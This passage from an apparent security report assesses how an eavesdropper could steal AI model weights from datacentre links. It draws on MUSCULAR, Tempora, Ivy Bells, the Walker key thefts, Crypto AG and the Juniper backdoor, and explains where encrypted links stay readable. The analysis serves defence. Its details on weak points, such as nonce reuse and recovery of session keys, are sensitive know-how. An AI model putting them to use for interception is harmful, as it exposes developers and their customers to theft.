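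The position at Microsoft was less clear. Schwartz (2013), in *Microsoft May Encrypt All Server-To-Server Communications*, reported that Dorothee Belz, one of the company's European vice presidents, told a committee of the European Parliament in November 2013 that transport between servers was "generally not encrypted". On 4 December Microsoft's general counsel, Smith (2013), promised in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* to encrypt customer content between datacentres across all its main services by the end of 2014. He wrote that Microsoft already did this for most Office 365 workloads and for storage on its Azure cloud, so some of the work probably came before the disclosure, though he gave no starting date. He also said Microsoft had no direct evidence that a government had breached its customers' data, but did not want to take chances.

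Google kept the change after the scandal had passed. Google (2017) described how its systems automatically encrypt traffic whenever it leaves a physical boundary controlled by the company or on its behalf, and gave data in transit between datacentres as an example. Google had come to treat its long-distance lines as outside that boundary, regardless of who owned the fibre.

### Tempora and the role of carriers

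In June 2013 the Guardian had revealed another GCHQ programme, Tempora, also using Snowden's documents. GCHQ began testing it in 2008 and had it fully running by late 2011. It copied internet traffic from fibre-optic cables and kept the content for three days and the metadata for thirty. By mid-2011, GCHQ had equipment on more than 200 links, each carrying 10 gigabits per second.

The companies that owned these cables, or the landing stations where undersea cables come ashore, knew about the interception. GCHQ called them "intercept partners" in its documents and reportedly paid some of them. They could not legally reveal the warrants they received, and the government could compel them to cooperate if they refused. GCHQ urged its staff to disguise the origin of the material in their reports because it feared a political scandal if the companies' role became public.

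Google and Yahoo, by contrast, said they had given no government access to their systems or datacentres. But they were customers, and the leaked documents attribute the access in MUSCULAR to an unnamed telecommunications operator. If that operator cooperated knowingly, then in both programmes the company running the line knew about the tap and the people sending data over it did not. Nobody has publicly established who the operator was, or whether it acted willingly or under a legal order. Techdirt suspected Level 3, which apparently supplied much of Google's fibre, because the carrier had said it could not talk about government requests. That is poor evidence, since a carrier under a general duty of secrecy would say the same whether or not it had helped with this programme.

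A company that leases its lines is in the position Google and Yahoo were in. Its contract may guarantee that no other customer's data will travel on the fibre, but the carrier's staff still need access to the cable and equipment rooms to make repairs. An agency with the carrier's help therefore does not have to break in. If the law forbids the carrier to disclose a warrant, asking it whether the line has been tapped is of little use. The carrier's managers may not know either, if only a few employees handle such orders. A long line may also cross several countries, each with its own rules on what a government can demand.

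Owning the cable helps somewhat, because a government that wants cooperation then has to approach the company itself, so the company learns of its interest. But the owner may still hire contractors to maintain the cable or rent space for equipment along the route, and both give outsiders access. A customer can protect its data from a carrier that cooperates with a government by encrypting the data before it reaches the carrier's equipment, provided the carrier never holds the keys.

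### How close is MUSCULAR to the theft of model weights?

MUSCULAR is the nearest public precedent for stealing weights from a link between datacentres. The agencies tapped lines that technology companies trusted and used to copy large amounts of data between their own sites. At least one of those companies, Google, is now a leading developer of frontier models. The agencies copied the whole data flow and worked out the companies' private data formats, which an eavesdropper seeking weights might also have to do.

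The agencies were after people's communications, though, and discarded most of the other data they found. They had no use for web pages that anyone could read, and they tried to filter out data from Google's web crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine. Like model weights, the crawler's data was a large company asset rather than correspondence between users. The agencies still copied it into their buffer along with everything else on the links, and they would have copied a file of model weights in the same way.

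NSA struggled with the volume of data it collected. When Yahoo moved a large number of mailboxes between datacentres, the traffic overwhelmed the agency's main analysis database, and NSA had to throttle the collection. The Verge's *Nsa secretly taps into google yahoo networks to collect information* (2013) reports that much of the traffic was backup copies of older information, and NSA's own analysts objected that it was not worth the volume. Weights would cause less of this trouble, since an eavesdropper would want one file and could ignore the rest. A 10-gigabit line at full speed carries 108 terabytes a day, so a buffer that holds three days of its traffic could store about 160 copies of a 2-terabyte model, the illustrative size used earlier. The line speeds in MUSCULAR are not public, and modern links are much faster, but storage was probably not the main obstacle even in 2013.

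On the other hand, MUSCULAR could miss a day of traffic and still produce intelligence the next day, while someone stealing weights needs a nearly complete copy of one version. If a developer rarely sends the full weights over a given link, a thief tapping it might wait a long time for a transfer. Reinforcement learning, however, makes some weight traffic much more regular.

The agencies also intercepted the traffic on British territory, where GCHQ had legal powers over the carriers, an advantage that a foreign spy service might lack. A foreign state that wanted the weights of an American model could not order a carrier in Wisconsin to help. It would need to recruit somebody there, tap the line without help, or wait for the data to cross a country where it had influence. The precedent therefore fits transfers between continents better than those between two American sites.

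Above all, the traffic in MUSCULAR was readable, so the case provides no evidence that anyone can steal weights from a properly encrypted link. Nor does it show how far a state would go to defeat the encryption. When Google announced its encryption project in 2013, Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said the aim was to make "dragnet surveillance impossible", and accepted that NSA would get into a particular system if it wanted to. Encryption makes it too expensive to read everybody's email, which forces an agency to concentrate on its most important targets, and these could well include the weights of a frontier model.

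There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing model weights by tapping a fibre, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Google was worried enough about such taps to start encrypting its links in 2012, yet it says it still did not know about MUSCULAR when the Post published the story.

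## How does an undersea cable differ from a company's private fibre on land?

The Soviet cable in the Sea of Okhotsk was a private line that the state owned and the military used, and it ran through waters the Soviet Union considered its own. In those respects it was more like the fibre between two of a company's datacentres than like most modern undersea cables, which have several owners and many customers. The Soviet cable and the company's fibre are less alike in where they run, how much data they carry and what an eavesdropper wants from them.

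### Ownership, access and law

| | Soviet cable, 1970s | Modern undersea cable | Private fibre on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Soviet state | A technology company, a carrier or a group of them | The company, or a carrier that leases to it |
| Repairs | Soviet ships | Specialised ships, often shared | Crews that arrive by road |
| Who can reach it | Very few navies | Few states at depth; staff at the ends | Staff, contractors and others along the route |
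| Inspection | No known checks for taps | Remote checks; ships come mainly for repairs | Remote checks; crews can visit |
| Users | The Soviet military | Many, often on separate fibres | One company, sometimes beside others in the same cable |
| Law | Soviet, in waters the state claimed | Several states' laws and the law of the sea | The law of each state it crosses |
| What the owner can measure | Faults on the line | Light, and the current that powers the cable | Light, if the company runs the equipment |

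The last two columns overlap, because technology companies now use much of the capacity under the sea. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon account for about 71 per cent of international undersea capacity, up from 10 per cent a decade ago, according to the Compute Law Blog, citing The Register. Even these companies often share a cable. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses cables that land in the United States. A footnote in its draft rules, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), lists a 2024 security agreement for a single cable, to which Google, Meta and the Philippine telephone company PLDT are all parties. A company can still reserve a pair of fibres inside a shared cable, usually under a long contract called an indefeasible right of use. Weights that cross an ocean may therefore travel on private fibre that lies on the seabed.

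Depth keeps most people away from an undersea cable. *Critical Undersea Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2026), from Britain's digital ministry (DCMS), describes much of the country's undersea infrastructure as lying unprotected on the seabed or just below it, but only a few states have the vessels to work on a cable in deep water. On land, anyone can see fibre hanging from utility poles, as the FCC's chairman remarked in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). A land line therefore also has to withstand attackers with far smaller budgets than a navy's.

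The owner of a land line can reach it more easily too. A crew can drive to a suspicious stretch of cable the same day, whereas the owner of an undersea cable has to wait for a ship. Companies rarely publish how often they inspect their land routes, so it is hard to tell how much they use this advantage.

Fibre that stays inside one country is under that country's criminal law, and its police can investigate. Far from shore, no state has general police powers over foreign ships, and the older cable laws are mostly about breaking cables. Britain's main offence of damaging an undersea cable dates from 1885 and refers to "telegraphic" communications. *Closing Legal Loopholes that Endanger Subsea Cable Infrastructure* (Check, 2026) proposes strict liability, more monitoring and tougher penalties to close such gaps. An eavesdropper who leaves a cable in working order may not have damaged it under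 these laws, although laws against interception or espionage may apply. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to care much about any of them. For a developer, it matters more which governments can order a carrier to cooperate, and fewer can do so if the route stays within one country.

The owner of an undersea cable can check it for electrical leakage, which most owners of private fibre on land cannot do. The cable contains a metal conductor that powers the amplifiers along the route. If the insulation fails, current leaks into the seawater, and the owner may notice even though the data still gets through. Industry representatives asked the FCC to exempt such faults from a proposed reporting duty when they did not affect service. The FCC refused in its draft, partly because a small fault may be the first sign of deliberate interference. According to The National Interest's *Intelligence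 Coup* (2020), American divers in the Sea of Okhotsk left the Soviet cable intact because cutting into it might have caused a short circuit and alerted its owner.

On land or at sea, a company can measure the light in a fibre only if it or its carrier has the equipment. A company that rents capacity and leaves the equipment to the carrier sees little beyond the arrival of its own data.

### From telephone lines to terabits

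The method used in Ivy Bells does not work on fibre. The American device picked up the magnetic field that an electric current produces outside a copper wire. Light in a glass fibre produces no comparable field outside the cable, so an eavesdropper has to capture some of the light. This is harder, and the owner can look for the loss of light.

The amount of data has changed even more. The National Interest describes the Soviet cable as about a dozen lines all talking at once, though other accounts mention dozens. The standard digital telephone channel, which came into use in the 1960s, carries 64,000 bits per second. Twelve such channels, recorded without a break for a year, would produce

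12 × 64,000 bits per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 24 trillion bits, or 3 terabytes.

The American recordings were on tape, so this only compares sizes. If a modern pair of fibres carries 20 terabits, or 2.5 terabytes, per second, it would carry the equivalent of that year of telephone calls in 1.2 seconds. In a day it would carry about 216,000 terabytes, enough to fill 7,200 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. The assumed speed is about one per cent of all international internet bandwidth, which was 1,835 terabits per second in 2025 according to the FCC's draft, citing the research firm TeleGeography.

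A recorder left on the seabed for months, like the US Navy's six-ton device, could not store all of that data. Sending it all onward would require a second line with about as much capacity as the first. Bulk collection from modern cables therefore needs buildings, electricity and a way to discard most of the data early. GCHQ had all of these on land for Tempora and still kept content for only three days.

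Model weights are an exception, because the illustrative 2-terabyte model is smaller than even the year of telephone calls. The eavesdropper's difficulty is picking out the transfer, which is a small part of a very large flow on a cable with many customers. A company's private fibre carries less unrelated traffic, so exclusive use, which companies value for security, makes the transfer easier to find. If the developer has encrypted the whole line, the transfer is harder to find in both settings.

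### Years of listening or a single transfer

Ivy Bells was valuable because it ran for years. A month of calls between Kamchatka and the mainland would have included some useful remarks, but the Navy wanted to follow Soviet missile tests, submarine patrols and war plans as they changed. Someone stealing a model, by contrast, needs only one complete, readable copy.

The longer a tap has to stay in place, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose an owner has a constant 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a tap, whether through an instrument, an inspection or an informant. A tap that has to last eight years, or 96 months, then survives with probability 0.95 to the power of 96, or about 0.7 per cent, while one that has to last a month survives with probability 95 per cent. Safeguards that would almost certainly have ended an operation like Ivy Bells would therefore almost certainly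 miss the theft of a model in a month. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real chance would not be constant, since an eavesdropper probably runs the greatest risk while installing the device. Even so, a safeguard that only catches a tap eventually is much less useful to a developer than it would have been to the Soviet navy.

A short operation also gives people fewer chances to betray it. The search for the person who betrayed Ivy Bells, Ronald Pelton, began with 954 names. Fewer people would need to know about the theft of a single file, and for less time, so a developer has less reason than the Soviets had to expect an insider to reveal the tap.

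The contrast is only partial. Developers replace their best models within months, so a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again, and a tap that stays in place could supply each new version. An eavesdropper may also have to wait for a full transfer if the link rarely carries one. In both cases, a developer who finds the tap can still prevent part of the loss.

### Is a cable easier to tap at sea or on land?

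Public assessments generally treat cables as easier to tap on land than at sea. *Security Tech Brief Subsea Cables*, from the Hertie School in Berlin, says this of undersea cables and calls a seabed tap "a highly challenging operation" whose feasibility is uncertain. UNCLOS Debate's *Undersea cables and the future of submarine competition* describes tapping modern fibre cables as theoretically possible but harder than cutting them. Domino Theory's *Cable wars from spy subs to fiber splicing spies* says spy agencies can tap a cable relatively easily if it lands on their own territory. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, includes espionage among the threats to landing stations.

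These are short judgements by outsiders, and anyone who has tapped a fibre on the seabed has good reason to keep it secret. They fit the leaked documents, but Tempora and MUSCULAR both collected data on British territory, where GCHQ had legal powers over the carriers.

The United States did not have that advantage in the Sea of Okhotsk. It tapped the cable on the seabed because both ends were on Soviet soil, where it could not send a team with a warrant. A foreign state trying to intercept weights sent between American datacentres would also lack that advantage, but the line may never cross the sea. The assessments above compare tapping on the seabed with tapping on land in the eavesdropper's own country, so they do not settle how hard it would be for a foreign state to tap a line secretly on American soil.

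### Damaged cables and foreign repair ships

Most recent news about undersea cables has been about damage. ENISA counts about 150 to 200 accidental faults a year, mainly from fishing and shipping. In November 2024 two data cables in the Baltic Sea broke within about a day of each other, and investigators looked into whether a Chinese ship had dragged its anchor across them. The FCC's draft cites a report on several cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025, which slowed connections between Europe, Asia and the Middle East. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) covers evidence and enforcement in another series of cases. Sabotage is often hard to prove because deliberate damage can look like an accident.

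These faults are not evidence of eavesdropping, and their number does not indicate how many taps there are. A cut stops the data, so the owner notices at once, whereas a tap is useful only while the data keeps flowing.

Cuts and taps also give operators different incentives. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that an outage is financially catastrophic for a cable operator, so private companies already have strong reasons to secure their cables. That is a good argument about cuts, but a passive tap causes no outage and costs the operator no revenue, at least until somebody finds it. The customer whose data it copies bears the loss, so a developer that leases a line can't assume that the operator's self-interest will protect the weights.

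Some of the suspicious activity at sea, such as surveying cables, might be preparation for sabotage, for a tap or for neither. According to DCMS, Britain's defence secretary revealed in April 2026 that British and allied forces had tracked Russian submarines on a mission to survey cables. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert Russian deep-sea exercise off Norway that spring.

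Damage to an undersea cable can also create an opportunity for eavesdropping, because a repair crew has to handle the cable. In July 2025 three Republican members of Congress wrote to Alphabet, Meta and Amazon about the role of Chinese-linked companies in maintaining cables, and asked whether the tech companies knew of any suspected hardware tampering or "optical signal tapping" during repairs (Marine Link, *US tech CEOs are asked to respond to concerns raised by lawmakers*, 2025). Their question is not evidence that a repair crew has ever installed a tap. The following month the FCC (2025) asked for comments on ways to encourage the use of American repair ships.

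A foreign crew is a smaller worry for fibre within one country, where the company or its carrier can hire local contractors, though it still has to trust them. *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) lists two shared maintenance agreements for the Atlantic, and a cable owner in such an agreement may have little say over which ship comes. The owner of a land link usually has more choice and can more easily send its own staff to watch.

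### New security rules

American regulators have given eavesdropping more attention than European regulators have. On 25 June 2026 the FCC voted to require licences for the owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment, which connects an undersea cable to the land network. The FCC (2026) called this equipment one of the most vulnerable parts of the system. The government committee that reviews cable licences had warned that a company controlled by a hostile state could lease capacity, install its own terminal equipment and "effectively operate a cable", which would let that state intercept or misroute data.

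According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), the final rules bar principal equipment made by companies controlled by "foreign adversaries", including China and Russia, and bar those companies from servicing the cables. Applicants that meet ten further standards can usually skip a separate security review. One standard is a promise to report security incidents within 72 hours, and the draft rules counted unauthorised access to data on the cable as such an incident. China demanded that Washington withdraw the measures, according to Specht's *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (2026).

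Much of this is not yet in force. The GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, gives 25 September 2026 as the effective date but lists many sections, including those with the fast-track standards, as delayed indefinitely. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, has asked the FCC to also require licensees to keep records of everyone who services the equipment, can modify it or can access it remotely.

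European measures focus more on damage. The EU Blue Economy Observatory (2026) describes a package of close to €350 million for cable projects, along with recommended protective measures, as a response to damage and possible sabotage. Britain's proposals of October 2026 include prison terms of up to 14 years for saboteurs and security duties for cable owners (Pearce, 2026, *UK to introduce new laws to protect subsea cable systems*).

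Frontier developers have an interest in these rules, and at least one, Anthropic, wrote to the FCC about them in January 2026. An industry group replied in May that the company had made technical errors and misunderstood where undersea cables are vulnerable (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC*, 2026).

The American cable rules do very little for fibre that stays on land, though. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, explains that even an undersea cable between two points in California needs no licence if it stays within US territorial waters. A land route from Wisconsin to Atlanta is even more clearly outside the rules. The rules do cover an undersea cable's terminal equipment inland, so they can affect a datacentre that houses the end of the cable, but they don't govern the company's private fibre beyond it. The developer has to set its own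 standard for who may supply, repair and inspect that fibre.

A company also has more freedom to monitor its private fibre on land. Instruments that use a fibre to sense vibrations can warn of interference with a cable, but under the sea they may also pick up passing vessels, which makes governments cautious. The FCC's draft would have made fast-track licensees give 30 days' notice, and obtain written non-objection from most of the reviewing agencies, before testing or using any sensing on a cable. Britain also plans a security framework for undersea sensing. A company does not need permission under the FCC's cable rules to install such instruments on its fibre between two American cities.

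### Which lessons of Ivy Bells carry over to private fibre?

The Soviets relied on their cable's location instead of encrypting its traffic, a mistake that is even harder to defend on land. Their cable lay in guarded waters, whereas a company's fibre runs under roads and across other people's property. Exclusive use of a fibre is therefore not a good enough reason to send secrets unencrypted.

Ivy Bells is also still good evidence of how much effort a state will put into reaching a target it values. If a government valued a frontier model as highly as the US Navy valued Soviet telephone calls, the cost and difficulty of reaching fibre on land would probably not deter it, though it might find a cheaper way to get the weights.

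The length of Operation Ivy Bells is a poor guide to how long a tap on private fibre would last. The Ivy Bells tap was on a remote copper cable that nobody seems to have checked for taps, and its recorder picked up the signal from outside the wire. A company on land can monitor the light in its fibre and send someone to inspect the cable, so a tap there might not last nearly as long, though it might not need to in order to capture a single weight transfer.

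## What does encrypting the link protect, and how has encryption failed?

If a tap can copy a whole weight transfer before anyone finds it, the developer depends on the copy being unreadable. Encryption makes the data unreadable between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. It does not prevent copying or protect the weights once they are decrypted. In the best-documented failures, the attackers obtained keys or tampered with equipment, so they did not need to break the cipher.

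### How two sites encrypt a transfer

The devices at the two ends of the link first check each other's identity. Each may hold a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for its key, or engineers may have loaded the same secret into both beforehand. Without this check, an active attacker could sit between the sites, agree a different key with each, and read everything while passing it on.

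Next, the two ends agree a key. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the usual method on the internet, they can do this while somebody listens. Suppose both sites use the public numbers 5 and 23. Site A picks the secret number 3, and site B picks 7. Each raises 5 to the power of its secret, divides by 23 and sends the other the remainder:

A sends 5³ mod 23 = 10, and B sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17.

Each site then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

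A computes 17³ mod 23 = 14, and B computes 10⁷ mod 23 = 14.

Both now have 14, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 10 and 17 but needs the 3 or the 7 to get to 14. With numbers this small, anyone can find one of these by trial and error. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a similar calculation on elliptic curves. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer reverse either calculation in a useful time, but a large quantum computer could. According to Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, the company's internal system ALTS therefore combines an elliptic-curve exchange with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers.

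The sender then divides the data into small numbered units, called frames on an Ethernet link and packets at the internet level. In AES-GCM, a widely used method, a cipher combines the key with each unit's number to produce a stream of random-looking bits. Wherever the stream has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the data. The receiver has the same key, so it can produce the same stream and flip the bits back.

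The sender also attaches an integrity tag, usually 16 bytes long, which it computes from the encrypted packet and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the tags differ. The tag reveals altered data but not copied data, because the original packet still arrives with a correct tag after a passive tap has copied it.

A failed check does not always mean an attack. Facebook (now Meta) once saw failures in a similar check that TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol, makes while setting up a connection. Its engineers ruled out tampering because the machines were on the company's private network, and after several days they traced the errors to a faulty instruction on a single processor. They were right, but they had trusted their private network just as Google and Yahoo had trusted theirs before MUSCULAR.

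Finally, the two ends replace the key at intervals, so that a stolen key exposes only part of the traffic. *Principle 1*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for users in Britain's health service, describes how the key-exchange protocol does this automatically on an encrypted connection between two sites. Google uses a different key for each connection.

### How a fast link runs out of packet numbers

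AES-GCM is safe only if the sender never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. If it does, the cipher produces the same stream of bits for two packets, and an eavesdropper who compares them can cancel the stream out:

(data 1 ⊕ stream) ⊕ (data 2 ⊕ stream) = data 1 ⊕ data 2,

where ⊕ means marking the positions in which two strings of bits differ. The eavesdropper then knows exactly how the two packets differ, and can read one of them if it already has the other. This would be a serious leak for a developer that sends many versions of the same model. Someone who had obtained an older version could use the comparison to work out the newer one.

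The sender therefore has to change the key before it runs out of numbers. MACsec, the standard for encrypting Ethernet links, originally gave each frame a 32-bit number, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, frames per key. The smallest Ethernet frame takes up 84 bytes on the line, including the compulsory gap before the next one. On a link of 400 gigabits per second:

84 bytes × 8 = 672 bits per frame

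400 billion ÷ 672 ≈ 595 million frames per second

4.3 billion ÷ 595 million ≈ 7.2 seconds.

A weight transfer would use larger frames. With ordinary full-size frames, which take up 1,538 bytes each, the numbers run out after about two minutes and twelve seconds. A device can change keys that often, but if a new key is late even once, the device has to stop sending or repeat a number. Fast links therefore use 64-bit counters. At 595 million frames per second, a 64-bit counter would last more than 900 years, so engineers can base the timing of key changes on other considerations.

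### Where the data remains readable

Engineers can encrypt a transfer at several layers of the network. Encryption at the lower layers protects everything sent over a line, while encryption at the higher layers protects the data along more of its route.

| Layer | What does the encrypting | Where the data is readable | What a tap on the fibre can still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | The equipment that produces the light signal | In that equipment, and behind it at each end | That the line is in use |
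| Ethernet (MACsec) | Two directly connected network ports | Inside each router or switch that decrypts the frames | Ethernet addresses, frame sizes and timing |
| Internet (IPsec) | Usually a gateway at each site | Between the gateway and the servers at each site | The gateways' addresses, the amount of data and timing |
| Application (TLS, ALTS) | The program that sends the data, or its machine | On the two machines at the ends | The machines' addresses, the amount of data and timing |

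MACsec is popular because network hardware can run it at almost the full speed of the line. Microsoft's *Azure networking encryption* explains that it uses a key shared only by two neighbouring network interfaces. On a route with several Ethernet links, the router at each junction decrypts every frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect* warns that MACsec does not provide end-to-end encryption across several links. A carrier that runs one of these routers can read the data there, and so can anyone else who controls the router. Optical amplifiers are less of a concern because they strengthen the light without decoding it.

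IPsec avoids this problem by keeping a packet encrypted from one gateway to the other, however many routers lie between them. But each gateway is a single device that handles a whole site's unencrypted traffic, which makes it a valuable target.

Encrypting data in the application leaves the fewest places where an outsider could read it. If Google's servers had encrypted emails this way before copying them to another datacentre, the agencies behind MUSCULAR would have collected ciphertext. But every program has to do its own encryption, so an overlooked backup tool will send its files unencrypted. A link encryptor at the edge of the site would encrypt those files too.

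A developer can encrypt at more than one layer. Google's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* recommends that customers add IPsec or TLS to MACsec, because MACsec on a line into Google's cloud stops at Google's edge routers. With application encryption alone, an eavesdropper can still see that one machine has sent another two terabytes, which could be enough to pick out a weight transfer for recording. Adding optical encryption hides the addresses as well as the content.

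The developer can also encrypt the weights file itself before sending it. Microsoft's *Encryption overview* calls this client-side encryption and notes that the cloud provider then has no access to the keys. It suits transfers through another company's storage, as with Cursor's updates, if that company only has to store the file. The machine that runs the model still has to decrypt the file.

### What Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta say they encrypt

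All four companies have published their own accounts of encrypting traffic inside their networks. Most were written for cloud customers, so they contain little about how the companies protect their own models.

In 2017, Google required its internal systems to check the integrity of traffic everywhere, but made encryption optional until traffic left the company's physical boundary. By April 2025, Google was encrypting traffic within and between datacentres using PSP, a protocol that can run on the network card.

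Google's account excludes the very fast connections between AI chips inside its supercomputers and the lines that join customers' datacentres to its own. The chip connections matter less for a long-distance tap because they do not run between distant sites. Connections between customers' machines that use external internet addresses are also not automatically encrypted. The account is about Google Cloud and does not separately describe the traffic of Google's own training runs.

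Amazon makes the broadest claim. In November 2025 it said that it encrypts all network traffic between its datacentres before the traffic leaves its secure facilities (AWS, 2025). *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*, a later, undated AWS guide, names optical encryption and MACsec as the methods. Customers' traffic between regions gets a second layer of encryption if it uses one of Amazon's standard connection services. Amazon manages the keys for both layers, so the second layer does not protect customers from Amazon or from anyone with enough access to its key systems.

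Amazon's guide also says that a customer's network administrator often cannot tell whether traffic is encrypted. The company now sells a tool that reports whether it is and can block unencrypted connections. For some connections to Amazon's services, the tool uses the port number and the service's settings rather than inspecting the packets, so it shows that the traffic should be encrypted without testing whether it is.

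Microsoft says on a web page that MACsec is on by default for all Azure traffic within and between regions whenever it leaves the company's physical control. The page is undated but refers to a change that most Azure services had completed by the end of August 2025. Default encryption is a large advance on 2013, when a Microsoft executive told the European Parliament that transport between servers was generally not encrypted. The statement covers Azure customers' traffic, and the page does not mention the links between Microsoft's own AI training sites.

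Meta has published the most about encryption in the application, but the least about its lines. Facebook's *Networking @Scale 2019 recap* describes a rule that all traffic crossing "unsafe" network links must use TLS. Facebook's *Enforcing Encryption at Scale* (2021) describes SSLWall, a program on each server that cuts off unencrypted connections across certain boundaries. It exempts some traffic, such as approved diagnostic tools and the messages routers use to find paths. The engineers wrote that they could now "confidently say that our traffic is encrypted". Meta (2026) reported in April that it had begun to protect "significant portions" of its internal traffic against future quantum computers, but gave no percentage.

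These accounts do not explain how Meta protects AI training across several sites. SSLWall works inside the server's operating system, which the machines in training clusters often bypass to exchange data faster. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes the new fibre network for this traffic in detail but does not mention encryption. Each pair of fibres can carry 51.2 terabits per second, and a single connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global network Meta had built over the previous ten years. Encrypting that much traffic would require dedicated hardware in the network. Meta may well have this hardware without having disclosed it, since companies have reasons not to publish every security measure.

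The clearest gap is on lines between a customer's own datacentre and a cloud provider. Microsoft does not encrypt traffic on its ExpressRoute private lines by default. Customers with the right kind of connection can switch on MACsec, but they have to supply the key and decide when to replace it. Amazon offers MACsec on its equivalent lines only at certain speeds and locations. A developer that trains a model in its own datacentre and sends the weights to a cloud provider therefore can't assume that the provider has encrypted the line.

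Data can also be exposed if a link keeps carrying traffic when encryption fails to start. While Facebook was introducing TLS, its servers accepted both encrypted and unencrypted connections, and its engineers kept a way to turn encryption off quickly if something broke. This was sensible for a service that had to stay online, but an error could leave data unprotected without interrupting the service. Amazon's newer Interconnect service sends customers' traffic only while the encryption session is active. For weights, stopping the transfer is safer, because a delayed model update does far less harm than a stolen model.

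### How the US Navy lost its keys

During the Cold War, the US Navy encrypted its radio messages mainly with a machine called the KW-7, which used keys on cards that were changed regularly. John Walker, a Navy communications and cipher technician, began selling these keys to the Soviet Union in 1968. After Walker retired in 1976, his recruit Jerry Whitworth, who did similar work, supplied him with keys.

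Walker mostly sold keys that had already expired. The person in charge of the keys had 72 hours to destroy an expired one, and Walker or Whitworth copied the key cards before they were destroyed. Every few months, Walker hid the copies for a Soviet agent to collect. The Soviets could record the Navy's encrypted messages as they were sent and read them once the keys arrived. They probably had a machine to decrypt the messages, because North Korea had captured the American ship Pueblo, with a working KW-7 aboard, in the same month that Walker first approached the Soviets. NSA's internal history cites ample indirect evidence that the machine went to a research centre near Moscow.

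How much the Soviets read is uncertain. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB officer who also exposed Pelton, said they had decrypted more than a million messages. A Russian who claimed to have run the decryption said in 1994 that only 25 people worked on it and that their daily output was low. The ring lasted about seventeen years, until the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. As with Ivy Bells, a person exposed it, in this case Walker's former wife. She had contacted the FBI in November 1984, but the agents who first heard her story did nothing.

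The Navy had also been overusing the KW-7. NSA calculated that above a certain volume of traffic, codebreakers might be able to attack it and a related machine, the KW-37, without the keys. It then found that the Navy routinely sent six times that much, because it used only two networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific. NSA doubted that the Navy would ever change its habits, so its technicians began designing an extra circuit board to make the machine safe at the existing volume. There is no public proof that the Soviets exploited the overuse. The episode is an early version of the packet-counter problem, in which a sound cipher becomes unsafe because its users send more data than its designers allowed for.

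After the Walker case, the Navy divided its traffic among more networks. In 1988, officials decided to put more emphasis on having two people control each key. NSA also pushed for electronic delivery of keys, which leaves fewer cards for someone to copy.

Modern key agreement can prevent Walker's method. If two devices run a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange for each session and then erase their secrets, there is no expired key to sell. Engineers call this forward secrecy. Somebody who later steals a device's certificate key might be able to impersonate the device, but could not use the key to read traffic recorded earlier.

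Not every encrypted link works this way. In a common MACsec set-up, one device creates the session key and sends it to the other, encrypted under a long-lived key that engineers have loaded into both. A thief with the long-lived key and a complete recording of the link could recover each session key and then the data. Facebook described a similar risk in its own system, where servers shared a key that let them resume earlier connections quickly. An attacker who obtained that key could have decrypted the traffic of every server that used it, so Facebook gave each service different keys and replaced them often.

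### Crypto AG

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly ran Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and could read its customers' messages even if the customers guarded their keys perfectly. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the two agencies rigged the machines from 1970 so that they could break the encryption, and more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG equipment. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post with reporting by German and Swiss broadcasters, revealed the operation, which had let the CIA read the messages of allies as well as adversaries for decades.

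A customer had little chance of noticing the weakness, because the machines encrypted and decrypted messages correctly and a weakened cipher can produce output that looks as random as a good one's. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality made the company look trustworthy, but it was not evidence about how the machines were designed.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had also known about the hidden ownership since 1993, and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages without telling the minister responsible for the service. These findings come from a Swiss parliamentary committee's 2020 investigation; Electrospaces (2020), a blog on signals intelligence, translated the summary. SecurityWeek reported the parliament's conclusion that the Swiss government shared responsibility for years of exports of "vulnerable" machines. Even in 2019, the intelligence service played down the importance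 of the case for its current work, according to the committee's report in German (GPDel, 2020).

### The Juniper backdoor

Crypto AG's owners had arranged the weakness themselves, but at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, an outsider apparently added one without the company's knowledge. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen gateways. Companies and the US government used these gateways to encrypt traffic between sites.

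Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software. The weakness was in the random numbers the gateways used to make their keys. In 2008 Juniper had started using Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Whoever chooses one of the constants in Dual EC can keep a matching secret that lets them predict the generator's later output. Two Microsoft researchers had described this danger in 2007.

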